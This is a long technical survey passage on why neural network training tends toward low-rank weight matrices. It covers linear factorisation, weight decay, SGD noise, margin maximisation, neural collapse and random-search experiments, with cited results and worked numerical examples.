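The identity start keeps everything diagonal in these examples, which makes them unusually simple. Li and colleagues asked whether gradient flow still adds directions one at a time when the measurements mix them together. They compare it with an explicit procedure that they call greedy low-rank learning. The procedure has these steps:

- Start from the zero matrix, and find the direction in which adding a small rank-1 matrix reduces the loss fastest.
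- Add a tiny amount of that direction, then run gradient descent with the rank limited to 1 until it stops making progress.
- If the result doesn't minimise the loss over all positive semidefinite matrices, find the best new direction from there, add a tiny amount of it, raise the rank limit to 2, and continue in the same way.

The procedure stops at the first rank where it finds a minimiser. It doesn't always find the lowest-rank fit, because each phase can end at a local optimum for its rank.

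Li and colleagues' main claim is that depth-2 gradient flow on W = UUᵀ follows the same path as this procedure as the initial weights shrink to zero. Near zero the loss is almost linear in W, so its negative gradient, Q, is almost constant. The factor U then follows dU/dt = QU, and its component along each eigenvector of Q grows as e^(μt), where μ is the eigenvalue. The component with the largest eigenvalue outgrows the others exponentially, so W is nearly rank 1 by the time it is large enough for the linear approximation to fail.

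For a convex loss, Li and colleagues show that if this rank-1 phase ends at a matrix that doesn't minimise the loss, the matrix is a saddle point. They also show that gradient flow from a random start has zero probability of converging to such a saddle. It stays near the saddle for a while and then leaves along the direction that most reduces the loss, which is the direction greedy learning would add next.

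For the first phase, the proof requires Q to have a unique largest eigenvalue that is positive, and the starting matrix to overlap with the corresponding eigenvector. For the later phases, it also requires gradient flow to arrive near each saddle with some component along the next escape direction. Li and colleagues expect this to hold generically but leave the justification to future work. Their experiments support the claim. For a 20 × 20 target of rank 3 with 30% of its entries visible, gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely with smaller initial weights.

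The closer together the eigenvalues are, the smaller the initial weights must be for training to pass through a phase near rank one. In the earlier example with targets 10 and 1, a start of 0.001 was small enough. With targets 10 and 9 and the same start, the second singular value is already about 2.8 when the first reaches 5, so there is no such phase. Even a start of 10⁻²⁰ leaves the second at about 0.08 at that point. With targets 10 and 1 and a start of 1, the second singular value is at its target from the beginning, and the effective rank only falls from 2 to 1.36.

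The theory assumes vanishingly small initial weights, which ordinary training doesn't use, and this is the biggest obstacle to applying it there. Greater depth reduces the problem. For problems that a rank-1 matrix can solve, Li and colleagues estimate that at depth 2 the part of W outside rank 1 scales as α^(1 − μ₂/μ₁), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two largest eigenvalues of Q and α is the starting size of the product. If μ₂/μ₁ is 0.9, this is α^0.1, and dividing α by a million shrinks that part only by a factor of about 4. At depth 3 or more, they prove that it is at most proportional to α, though only for identity initialization and under further regularity conditions. They also find that going much deeper than 3 adds little. Arora and colleagues saw a matching pattern in their matrix completion experiments. Smaller initial weights lowered the rank at depth 2 but had no visible effect at depth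 3, where the starting size they had chosen was already small enough.

### Norms against rank

The nuclear-norm conjecture might have failed only because it named the wrong norm. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, rule this out with a matrix small enough to write down. Three of its four entries are visible and the fourth, x, is hidden:

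| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

The determinant is −1 for every x, so every fit has rank 2 and its two singular values multiply to 1. At x = 0, both singular values are 1, the nuclear norm has its minimum of 2, and the effective rank is 2. At x = 100, the singular values are about 100 and 0.01, and the effective rank is about 1.001. A training method therefore can't both keep a norm small and bring the effective rank down to one, because a small norm requires x to stay within a bounded range and lowering the effective rank to one requires x to grow without bound.

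Under gradient flow at depth 2 or more, the determinant of the product never changes sign because, by the growth equation, a singular value changes ever more slowly as it approaches zero and so can't cross it. If the determinant starts positive, the product of the diagonal entries must always exceed the product of the off-diagonal ones. Fitting the data pushes both off-diagonal entries to 1 and the lower-right entry to 0. When the off-diagonal entries are 1 and the lower-right entry has reached 0.01, x must be greater than 100. As the loss falls to zero, x therefore grows to infinity, every norm grows with it, and the effective rank falls to one.

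The proof assumes gradient flow, balanced factors and a positive determinant at the start. The determinant condition holds with probability one half under common random initialisations. Razin and Cohen prove separately that the loss reaches zero, but only for depth 2 and an identity start. In experiments with ordinary gradient descent at several depths, the hidden entry grew as the loss fell, most clearly at depth 3 or more. The example is also fairly robust, since if the visible 0 is replaced by a small number ε, x no longer diverges but still grows to order 1/|ε|.

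This refutes the idea that gradient descent in matrix factorisation minimises some norm, which may differ between architectures. It doesn't strictly refute the 2017 conjecture, because that covers only cases where the solutions approach a limit, and here they diverge to infinity.

Li and colleagues close that gap with a symmetric 4 × 4 completion problem. The visible entries are 1 at position (1, 3), 100 at (1, 4) and (2, 3), and their mirror images. The rank-1 matrix vvᵀ with v = (1, 100, 1, 100) fits them all and has a nuclear norm of 20,002. A rank-2 matrix also fits and has a nuclear norm of only 400. As the initial weights shrink to zero, gradient flow converges to the rank-1 matrix, provided the start overlaps with the leading direction. This limit does not minimize the nuclear norm, so the original conjecture is false.

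Rank minimisation is thus the better description, but it describes only a tendency. Razin and Cohen's example also shows that a low-rank solution can predict poorly. The hidden entry serves as the test data, and the network's prediction for it keeps growing as long as training continues.

### Weight decay as a penalty on singular values

Weight decay favours low rank in linear networks through a different mechanism, which does not depend on small initial weights. Many sets of factors give the same product, and the penalty on squared weights favours the cheapest set. To write a number s as a product of N numbers with the smallest sum of squares, make each of them s^(1/N), which costs N · s^(2/N). The same holds for each singular value of a matrix, so the cheapest way to represent W costs

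N · Σₖ σₖ^(2/N)

The sum is a Schatten penalty, which adds up the singular values after raising each to a power, here 2/N. Wang and Jacot (2024), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, write the exponent as 2/L for depth L and credit the result to earlier work. The result requires only that the hidden layers be wide enough to represent any W. It describes which matrices minimise the penalised loss, but does not show that training will find them.

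At depth 2, the weight decay penalty is exactly twice the nuclear norm. The 2017 conjecture that gradient descent minimises this norm without a penalty was wrong. At greater depths, the penalty favours low rank more strongly. For example, at depth 2 the penalty is 4 whether the singular values are 1 and 1 or 2 and 0. At depth 4, it is 8 for the first pair and about 5.7 for the second.

Weight decay doesn't always favour the same solution as gradient flow from small weights. In Razin and Cohen's 2 × 2 problem, every Schatten penalty is smallest when the hidden entry x is 0, where the effective rank is 2. If training fully minimised the penalised loss, a weak enough penalty would keep x near zero. Unpenalised gradient flow sends x to infinity in half of all random starts, which brings the effective rank down to 1.

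### One-way jumps in rank

At depth 3 or more, the exponent 2/N is below 1, so the penalty is no longer convex. The penalised loss can then have several local minima of different ranks. The zero matrix is always one of them. Gradient descent can avoid minima whose rank is too low to fit the data if the weight decay and step size are small enough, but it can get stuck at one whose rank is higher than necessary.

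Wang and Jacot show that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from randomly chosen data, can move from higher to lower rank but not back. Each step in their setting uses one visible entry of the matrix. They define a region of factors that are approximately balanced, bounded in size and approximately of rank r or less. SGD has a positive probability of entering this region from any starting point, and it never leaves once inside.

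Rank can fall by chance, though this is unlikely. If SGD draws entries from the same r columns for a long time, the data do nothing to maintain the other columns, and weight decay shrinks them almost to nothing. The rank can't rise again because weight decay exceeds growth when a singular value is small. In continuous time, weight decay of strength λ shrinks a singular value σ of the product at the rate 2λNσ, while the growth equation gives a rate of Nσ^(2−2/N)g. Decay is therefore faster whenever σ^(1−2/N) · g is less than 2λ. With depth 4, λ = 0.001 and g = 1, this holds for any singular value below 4 × 10⁻⁶. At depth 2 the exponent 1 − 2/N is zero, so the comparison doesn't depend on σ, and being small doesn't stop a singular value from growing again.

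The theorem's conditions are far from ordinary training. The proof requires SGD to draw entries independently, so that it can pick the same ones repeatedly, whereas practitioners usually shuffle the data and use each entry once per pass. The proof also requires an extremely small step size, and the waiting time for a jump can be, in Wang and Jacot's words, "absurdly large". The theorem guarantees only a probability of (r/d)^T for a jump to rank r within T steps, where d is the smaller dimension of the matrix. For d = 10, r = 9 and T = 1,000, that is about 10⁻⁴⁶. This is a lower bound, and the true probability may be much higher.

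Jumps do occur in small experiments with larger steps. Wang and Jacot trained a depth-3 network on a 2 × 2 completion problem with strong weight decay, and the product of its weight matrices dropped to rank 1 after about 2,000 steps. They also copied the network at various points in the run and trained each copy with much weaker decay, so that it could fit the data closely. Only the copies made after the jump recovered the missing entry. On a variant of the problem, all five depth-4 networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five depth-3 networks did.

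The theorem applies to every rank down to 1, so with enough steps SGD reaches approximately rank 1, even when fitting the data requires a higher rank. Wang and Jacot therefore suggest training with weak decay first, to reach a sufficient rank, and then letting the noise lower the rank to the right level.

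## What lowers rank in nonlinear networks

The equations for linear networks track the singular values of a single matrix, the product of all the layers. A ReLU network has no single product for all inputs, because different inputs switch on different units. Theorists therefore study the rank of each weight matrix separately, and many proofs start from the fact that training favours small weights. Weight decay favours them by design, and something similar happens in classification without any penalty.

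### Margin maximisation

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by β multiplies its output by a fixed power of β. A three-layer ReLU network without biases is homogeneous with power 3, so doubling every weight makes the output eight times larger.

Suppose such a network sorts inputs into two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1 and a single output f(x). The margin of an example is y · f(x), which is positive when the network classifies the example correctly. The usual training loss, the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−margin)), falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero. Once every example is classified correctly, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss. The weights therefore grow without limit, and only their direction, meaning their relative values, can converge.

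The example with the smallest margin largely determines that direction. If two examples have margins of 1 and 2, doubling the weights of a three-layer network raises the margins to 8 and 16. The losses are then about 0.0003 and 0.0000001, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from the first example. The best direction is the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a given size of the weights. Equivalently, it solves this problem, where θ stands for all the weights together:

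minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every example i

Lyu and Li, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, proved in 2020 that gradient flow on a homogeneous network converges in direction to a KKT point of this problem, a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. The theorem, as stated in *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2022), requires the average loss on the n training examples to fall below ln 2 / n at some time, which guarantees that the network classifies all of them correctly. A KKT point may not be even a local optimum, which weakens several of the results below.

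### A low-rank solution that training misses

Small weights don't always mean low rank. Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, show this with two training examples. Their network has two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, and trains on squared error. The training inputs are unit vectors between 90 and 180 degrees apart, and their targets point in different directions. The second weight matrix must have rank 2 to produce those targets, but the first could have rank 1.

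In the experiment, the inputs are (1, 0.99) and (−1, 0.99), rescaled to length 1. If the rows of the first matrix are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), one hidden unit responds only to the first input and the other only to the second. The second layer can then map each input to its target. The rows point in opposite directions, so the matrix has rank 1.

Gradient flow doesn't find this solution. A unit that is active on only one input receives a gradient only along that input, so a row that starts near zero ends up pointing roughly along one of the inputs. The two rows are then about 91 degrees apart instead of 180, and the stable rank is about 1.98 out of a possible 2. Timor and colleagues prove that the first matrix has rank 2 whenever gradient flow starts from small enough weights and fits the data. They also prove that if the second layer starts at zero, the matrix stays well away from rank 1 with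 a probability of at least about 1/8 for these inputs. The true probability seems to be much higher, since 79 of 288 training runs fitted the data and none of those came close to rank 1.

A linear network would need rank 2 to fit these targets. The ReLU makes a rank-1 solution possible, but training does not converge to it. This refutes the general claim that gradient flow minimises rank in ReLU networks. But the matrix is only 2 × 2, so we can't infer from this example whether a layer with 1,000 units would use two directions or hundreds.

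### Deep networks with small weights

Timor and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction, for deep networks. Suppose a network with k layers fits the data, and none of its weight matrices has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) above B. Now take a deeper network with k′ layers, at least as wide, and give it the smallest weights that fit the same data. For regression with non-negative targets, its layers satisfy

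average of σ₁ / ‖W‖ ≥ B^(−k/k′)

Here σ₁ is a layer's largest singular value and ‖W‖ is its Frobenius norm. The ratio σ₁/‖W‖ is 1 divided by the square root of the stable rank, so it equals 1 only for a rank-1 matrix.

The proof constructs a deep network with small weights, though not necessarily the smallest possible. Its first k layers copy the shallow network, and each remaining layer has a single unit that passes the output on. Rescaling the layers gives each a norm of at most B^(k/k′), which approaches 1 as depth grows. The smallest-weight solution has the same norm in every layer, so that norm is also at most B^(k/k′). The theorem assumes that some input of length at most 1 has a target of at least 1, so the layers together can't shrink that input. The layers' largest singular values therefore average at least 1, and dividing by the common norm gives the bound.

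The bound is weaker for classification because ReLU blocks negative numbers, so the extra layers need two units to pass on both signs. As the network gets deeper, the bound approaches a stable rank of 2 instead of 1. The table gives the stable rank each bound allows if all layers have the same stable rank, for data that a three-layer network with B = 10 can fit.

| Depth | Regression | Classification |
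|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 16.5 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.15 | 2.3 |

Width doesn't appear in either bound, so the figures are the same for layers of 100 units and 10,000 units. But the bounds only constrain an average across layers. At depth 100, the regression bound would allow seven layers to have a stable rank of 100 if the other 93 had rank 1. The construction has a similar structure, in which a few layers do the computation and the others pass on the result.

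The biggest assumption is that training finds the smallest weights that fit the data. For classification, margin maximisation guarantees only a KKT point. Squared error has no comparable guarantee, so Timor and colleagues appeal to weight decay, but training might still stop at a local minimum. Kang and colleagues' theorem about shifted inputs builds on Timor and colleagues' result.

### Nearly orthogonal data

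Frei and colleagues avoid that assumption by restricting the data. They train only the first layer of a two-layer network with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a constant γ between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. The inputs must be nearly perpendicular to one another. For n inputs of equal length, the cosine of the angle between any two must be at most γ³/(3n) in absolute value.

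Under this condition, the margin problem has only one KKT point, which is the global optimum. At that point, hidden units whose output weights have the same sign have identical input weights, so the first weight matrix has rank at most 2, however wide the layer is. Frei and colleagues also prove that, from any initial weights, gradient flow classifies all the training data correctly at some finite time and therefore approaches this low-rank limit.

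This low rank can be harmful because the trained network separates the classes with a flat boundary, even when the correct rule is nonlinear. If the data form four clusters and opposite clusters share a label, any flat boundary misclassifies half of the new examples, although the network still fits its training data perfectly.

The condition is demanding. With 100 examples and γ = 0.5, every cosine must be below 1/2,400. Random directions would satisfy this only in roughly 100 million dimensions. In experiments with 10,000 dimensions, rank still fell, and it fell faster from smaller initial weights.

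Frei and colleagues show that, with a smoothed activation, a single step of ordinary gradient descent can reduce the stable rank to a constant that doesn't depend on the width. When the initial weights are tiny, the output is close to zero for every example, so all examples contribute about equally to the gradient. Each unit's first step then points roughly along Σ yᵢxᵢ or directly away from it. If this step is much larger than the initial weights, all the rows of the weight matrix end up nearly parallel.

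They also tested a 512-unit ReLU network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. This dataset doesn't meet the condition. A random first layer of this shape has a stable rank of about 258. From the default initialization, the stable rank never fell below 74.0 in a million steps. From an initialization 50 times smaller, it fell to 3.25, with almost the same accuracy on training and test data. The scale of the initial weights matters as much here as in linear networks, and the default scale lowered the rank far less than the theory of small weights suggests.

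### Linear layers at the end of a network

In linear networks, gradient flow keeps the difference W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ constant for neighbouring layers W₁ and W₂. *Training Invariances and the Low-Rank Phenomenon* (Le and Jegelka, 2022) shows that the same holds inside a ReLU network for units that are active on all the training examples. Units in a linear layer always meet this requirement.

Le and Jegelka prove low rank by working backwards from the output. In binary classification the final layer is a single row, so it has rank 1. As the weights grow without limit, the constant difference becomes negligible by comparison, so the layer before the last must also approach rank 1 if the units between the two are linear. The same argument then applies to the layer before that. The proof assumes that the signs of the weights eventually stop changing. It applies with any ReLU network in front of the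 linear layers, but for linear convolutions and residual blocks it gives a weaker bound than rank 1.

The proof fails at the first ReLU layer because two units that are active on different examples receive different gradients, so the matrix difference no longer stays constant. For each unit, the difference between the squared norms of its incoming and outgoing weights is still conserved, but this constrains only the size of the rows, not their directions. The proof therefore covers only a stack of linear layers at the end of a network. Most binary classifiers have just one linear layer there, and its weight matrix is a single row, which has rank 1 regardless of training.

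### Weight decay with mini-batches

With weight decay, a different argument covers nearly every layer of nearly every architecture. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, consider stochastic gradient descent with learning rate μ, batch size B and a penalty of λ times the squared weights. Each step multiplies a weight matrix by 1 − 2μλ and subtracts μ times the batch gradient G. Writing out the last n steps gives

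W_T = (1 − 2μλ)ⁿ W_{T−n} − μ Σⱼ (1 − 2μλ)^(j−1) G_{T−j}, with j running from 1 to n

The first term is what remains of the old weights, which shrinks exponentially with n. The second term contains n gradients, each of rank at most B in a fully connected layer, so their sum has rank at most nB. Once n is large enough to make the first term small, the current weights are therefore close to a matrix of rank at most nB. This argument doesn't rely on assumptions about the data, the initialization or how well the network fits.

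The resulting bound is extremely loose, though. With a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, each step multiplies the old weights by 0.9999. If the norm of the weights stays constant, the old weights take about 46,000 steps to fade to a tolerance of 1%. With a batch size of 128, the bound on the rank is then 46,000 × 128, or about 5.9 million. Galanti and colleagues' theorem allows the old weights to be up to twice as large as the current ones, which raises the figures to about 53,000 steps and a rank of 6.8 million. Common training software defines λ so that the shrinking factor is 1 − μλ, which would double both figures. The rank of a layer 1,000 units wide can't exceed 1,000 anyway, so the bound doesn't restrict it further.

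Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose. To show that it isn't always vacuous, they trained a network 10,000 units wide with a batch size of 6 and weight decay of 0.008. At a tolerance of 30%, the bound on the rank is about 7,100. But a random 10,000 × 10,000 matrix lies within about 14% of a matrix of that rank, in Frobenius norm, so even here the bound doesn't distinguish a trained layer from an untrained one.

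The bound is loose because it counts every gradient as if it pointed in entirely new directions. Gradients from nearby steps overlap heavily, so the true rank can be far lower than nB. The argument still predicts which settings should lower the rank, and experiments support these predictions. Galanti and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and counted the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest one. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the average count across layers. They found the same trends in other architectures, including a plain fully connected network and a vision transformer.

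### Is weight decay necessary?

Galanti and colleagues claim that weight decay is necessary for the bias toward low rank. In their experiments, batch size had hardly any effect on rank without weight decay. But their theorem can't establish necessity, because it gives only an upper bound. As the weight decay coefficient λ approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity, so it allows any rank.

Frei and colleagues' theorem contradicts the general claim that low rank requires weight decay, since it proves rank 2 without it. Their CIFAR-10 experiment also reached a stable rank of 3.25 with small initial weights. The results differ partly because the papers use different measures of rank. As in linear networks, weight decay shrinks the singular values that learning doesn't change. Without it, these are usually well above a thousandth of the largest one, so Galanti and colleagues' count includes them.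 The stable rank can still be low if a few learned directions dominate the matrix. Weight decay therefore seems necessary for low rank by a strict count from ordinary initial weights, but not for low rank in general.

### When the data form clusters

At a point where training with weight decay comes to rest, the penalty and the gradient cancel. If the penalty is λ/2 times the squared weights, every weight matrix satisfies

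λW = −∇L(W)

where L is the loss without the penalty. The weights are then a multiple of the gradient, and anything that lowers the rank of the full gradient also lowers the rank of the weights.

Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, apply this to clustered representations. Suppose 50,000 training images in ten classes have collapsed to ten points at some layer, one for each class. Later layers receive the same input for every image in a class, so each class adds only a rank-1 matrix to their gradients. The gradients have rank at most 10, and so do the weights. For a full batch, this is a far tighter bound than the 50,000 given by counting examples.

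Their theorem also covers approximate clusters. For K clusters, the distance from a later weight matrix to the nearest matrix of rank K or less is at most

(M/λ) × (mean squared distance from each example to its cluster's centre)

The distance includes differences in the labels. The bound depends on the square of this distance because deviations from the centre average to zero, so their first-order effects on the gradient cancel. Halving the spread of the clusters cuts the bound to a quarter if M stays the same. M measures how sharply the gradient curves between examples, and it depends on the trained weights, so the bound can't be used to predict the rank before training. The proof also requires a smoothness that plain ReLU lacks.

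Zangrando and colleagues called this effect neural rank collapse in an earlier version of their paper. They tested it on artificial data with ten classes, training four-layer networks at many combinations of weight decay and cluster spread. For every strength of weight decay, all the matrices had essentially rank 10 once the clusters were tight enough. With looser clusters, stronger weight decay brought the matrices closer to rank 10.

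This explains low rank if the representations cluster, but it doesn't show that they will. Zangrando and colleagues prove separately that complete clustering at every intermediate layer minimises the weight penalty, under conditions that include a first layer as wide as the number of training examples, which would be 50,000 units for CIFAR-10.

For two-layer networks, *Towards Better Generalization* (2024) proves that weight decay brings the trained weights close to a matrix of rank 2. Its bound on the distance is inversely proportional to the difference between a certain function's values at two training examples, so the guarantee is strong only if that difference is large. Extending the result to deeper ReLU networks remains an open problem.

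### Low rank without a good fit

The same stationary condition leads to low rank even in networks that fit the data poorly. *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* shows that every weight matrix of a deep linear network with one output has rank 1 at any stationary point of gradient descent with weight decay. For nonlinear homogeneous networks, the paper gives a lower bound on the average ratio σ₁/‖W‖. This bound rises with λ and holds even if the network classifies nothing correctly.

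In one of the paper's experiments, networks with two hidden layers of ten units were trained on 1,000 random points with rapidly alternating labels. The average ratio rose with weight decay even while the networks made many mistakes. So low rank in a trained network may only reflect strong weight decay, and isn't evidence that the network has learned the simple structure of its task.

The bound is weak at ordinary settings. The paper's experiments on merging networks used λ = 0.0001 and a network with 100 inputs, hidden layers of 1,000 and 100 units, and one output. With these settings, the logistic-loss bound guarantees an average ratio of at least about 0.003. But the average is at least 0.4 for any weights, because each hidden matrix has a rank of at most 100 and therefore a ratio of at least 0.1, and the output layer is a single row with a ratio of 1.

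The paper also defines "stable rank" as ‖W‖/σ₁, the square root of the usual quantity. By this definition, a random square matrix of GPT-J's width, 4,096, has a stable rank of about 32 instead of 1,024. The small values the paper reports for GPT-J and Phi-2 are therefore weaker evidence of low rank than they would be under the usual definition.

The merging results matter more for unfamiliar inputs. For a two-layer ReLU network whose first layer trains with step size η, suppose the training inputs have length at most 1 and a new input x′ has an inner product of at most ε with each of them. After t steps, the first layer's response satisfies

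‖W_t x′‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)ᵗ ‖W₀x′‖ + ε/λ

Gradient updates only add multiples of the training inputs to the rows of W, so they can't create a response to an input perpendicular to all of them. Weight decay shrinks the response left over from the initial weights, by a factor of about 22,000 in 100,000 steps when ηλ = 0.0001. This guarantee is fragile if the input isn't exactly perpendicular, because the second term of the bound divides the inner product by λ. If λ is 0.0001, an inner product of only 0.01 raises the bound to 100.

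This explains why adding the weight matrices of two networks trained on perpendicular sets of inputs gives a network that does well on both tasks. Each network's weights barely respond to the other's inputs. In the experiments, adding the matrices worked on perpendicular tasks when weight decay was strong enough. It failed when the two networks had trained on overlapping inputs with different labels.

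### Noise in the labels

Noise can have effects similar to weight decay. Suppose a model's output is ab, the product of two weights, and let r be its current error, ab minus the label. One gradient step on half the squared error, with step size η, changes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra. A little algebra shows that the step also turns a² − b² into

(a² − b²)(1 − η²r²)

Without noise, training drives r to zero and the imbalance between a and b stops changing. Adding fresh random noise to the label at every step keeps r fluctuating, and the imbalance shrinks until a and b are equal in size. Weight decay would lead to the same pair.

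Noise can even remove a weak unit. Suppose a and b are both tiny, the true label is 0.04, and the noise adds either 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each step multiplies a + b by 1 + ηy, where y is the noisy label. Two steps, one with each sign of noise, therefore multiply it by (1 + 0.04η)² − η². At η = 0.1 this is 0.998, so the unit tends to shrink toward zero even though it would grow without the noise. At η = 0.01 it is 1.0007, and the unit tends to grow.

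Researchers call this effect stochastic collapse. In Wang and Jacot's theorem for linear networks, weight decay keeps small singular values from growing back, while here noise alone keeps them small. This effect also suggests a second reason high learning rates might lower rank, besides faster forgetting of old weights. But the calculation covers only one unit and one input. In a large network, noise from different examples pushes the weights in different directions, so the effect could be much weaker.

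### When low rank conflicts with neural collapse

In neural collapse, the class means become equally spaced, so with ten classes they span nine dimensions once centred. If the collapse happens several layers before the output, weight decay may favour even fewer dimensions.

Suppose ten classes enter a stack of ReLU layers as ten perpendicular vectors of length 1. Every layer could pass these vectors on unchanged. Each input then scores 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, and each layer's squared weights add up to 10.

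The other option is to squeeze the classes into a plane. The first layer of the stack sends them to ten points spread evenly over a quarter circle, and the last layer scores each class by the inner product with its own point. Both layers again cost 10. Neighbouring points are only 10 degrees apart, so the correct class leads its neighbour by just 1 − cos 10°, or about 0.015. The layers in between must therefore amplify the signal about 66 times to give the same lead of 1, but they need only rank 2. The total squared weights of the two options depend on the number of layers:

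| Layers in the stack | Ten perpendicular directions | Ten points in a plane |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 118 |
| 7 | 70 | 73 |
| 12 | 120 | 66 |
| 32 | 320 | 99 |

In a shallow stack, the plane requires too much amplification to be worthwhile. In a deep one, each layer has to amplify only slightly, and the benefit of passing on two dimensions instead of ten outweighs the drawback of amplifying. Both options keep every class at a single point, so the conflict is with the equal spacing, not the clustering.

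*Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) studies this conflict in a simplified model that treats the representations entering the last layers as free variables. It reports that clustering within classes remains optimal in this model, but the other properties of neural collapse can fail. Its experiments include a residual network with four fully connected layers on top, trained to classify CIFAR-10 images. In that network, weight decay clearly affected the average rank, and higher learning rates tended to lower it, though less consistently. In experiments on handwritten digits with standard weight decay, decay strength was again a crucial predictor of the final rank.

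Zangrando and colleagues' proof that clustering is optimal excludes representations with a rank below the number of classes. They expect such solutions to be exceptional, because the existing proof of their optimality covers only a very particular setting. The example above gives some reason to doubt this for deep networks, since the advantage of the lower-rank solution grows with every added layer. But training may not find the optimal arrangement, and equally spaced classes do appear in practice. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (2024) examines why. If the classes have fully collapsed and training with weight decay has converged, later layers have a rank no higher than the number of classes, whether or not the classes are equally spaced. It remains open how far below that number the rank falls.

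## The effect of depth, with and without gradient descent

So far, depth has lowered rank in two ways. In linear networks, gradient descent grows large singular values faster than small ones, and in ReLU networks, extra layers let low-rank solutions have a smaller sum of squared weights. Huh and colleagues propose a third explanation, which needs neither gradients nor small weights. They conjecture that a larger share of a deeper network's possible weight settings gives low-rank representations, so almost any ordinary search is likely to end at such a setting. They regard this as a complement to the gradient-based explanations. If weights are instead guessed at random until they fit the data, the preference for low rank should persist if the share of settings matters, but disappear if only gradient descent does.

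### Random networks

Huh and colleagues drew 4,096 random weight settings for networks 32 units wide, with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers. They fed in 256 random inputs and measured the rank of the resulting representations with their entropy measure. Rank fell as layers were added, in both linear and ReLU networks and for both normal and uniform weights. The rank distributions for different depths overlapped only slightly.

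In the linear case, each random matrix stretches some directions more than others, and multiplying such matrices compounds the unevenness. Suppose each of L matrices is n × n, with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/n. Their product has an average squared singular value of 1, and for large n its largest squared singular value is about (L+1)^(L+1)/L^L. The stable rank of the product is therefore about n · L^L/(L+1)^(L+1). For one matrix this is the n/4 from the random-matrix baseline. At width 1,000 it falls as follows:

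| Layers | Stable rank of the product |
|---|---|
| 1 | 250 |
| 2 | 148 |
| 4 | 82 |
| 8 | 43 |
| 16 | 22 |

Huh and colleagues prove the corresponding result for effective rank, which falls with every added layer when the width is infinite.

### Other optimisers and starting points

Training could still undo this, so Huh and colleagues trained linear networks of depth 1, 2, 4 and 8 on a regression problem with six optimisers. Four use gradients: stochastic gradient descent, Nesterov momentum, Adam and L-BFGS. The two that don't are CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that repeatedly samples new weights around the most successful ones so far, and random search, which drew 100,000 networks and kept the best. Deeper networks ended with lower rank under all six optimisers.

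Random search is the most direct test of the conjecture, but it was the only method that did not reach zero training error. Its result therefore describes the best of many random networks rather than a network that has learned the task. CMA-ES is better evidence because it fit the data without gradients. But it still moves through nearby weight settings, so small factors might slow the growth of singular values, as they do in gradient descent.

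Deep networks also start with lower rank, which could explain why they end with it. To test this, Huh and colleagues trained linear networks on a target of rank 24 and started the shallow ones from the weight distribution of a 32-layer network. The shallow networks still ended with higher rank than the deep ones, so starting rank can't be the whole explanation. However, the growth equation for linear networks also predicts this result. The deepest networks also did not fit their training data, so some of their lower rank may come from directions that training had not yet learned.

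A cleaner comparison used ReLU networks that all reached zero training error. Training moved their rank toward the target's, but deeper networks still ended with lower rank than shallower ones. Networks with 4 or 8 layers did best on held-out data.

### Guessing until the weights fit

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) analyses Guess and Check, a random search that continues until it fits the data. In the paper's matrix sensing problem, the true matrix has rank 1, and the measurements approximately preserve the size of any matrix of rank 2 or less. Each guess is a linear network with Gaussian weights, rescaled so that the product of its weight matrices has norm 1.

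For a deep enough network, nearly every guess is close to rank 1. The difference between two rank-1 matrices has rank at most 2, so if a guess and the true matrix give similar measurements, they must be close to each other. Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of a guess that fits the measurements but predicts badly is at most a constant divided by the depth. In experiments with 5 × 5 matrices and 15 measurements, Guess and Check approached the accuracy of gradient descent as depth rose to ten.

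This result is the best support for the parameter-volume conjecture, but its target has rank 1, and a deep random network produces nearly rank-1 matrices regardless of the data. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect success on a rank-3 target.

Width has the opposite effect. If the depth stays fixed while the hidden layers widen, the product approaches a matrix of independent Gaussian entries. The measured part of such a matrix carries no information about the rest. Alexander and colleagues prove that, for linear networks and some nonlinear ones, Guess and Check then does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. Gradient descent from small initial weights still predicted well at every width they tried with linear and tanh activations. So in wide, shallow networks, the preference for low rank must come from gradient descent. Practical networks tend to be wide relative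 to their depth. For example, GPT-J is 4,096 wide, and *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) puts the depth of frontier models at around a hundred layers.

The evidence from image classifiers concerns accuracy, not rank. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) compared random and gradient-trained networks that fitted a small training set perfectly. Added depth had a similar effect on both kinds, making their predictions worse, which supports an explanation based on architecture. Greater width improved predictions, which Peleg and Hein attribute to stochastic gradient descent.

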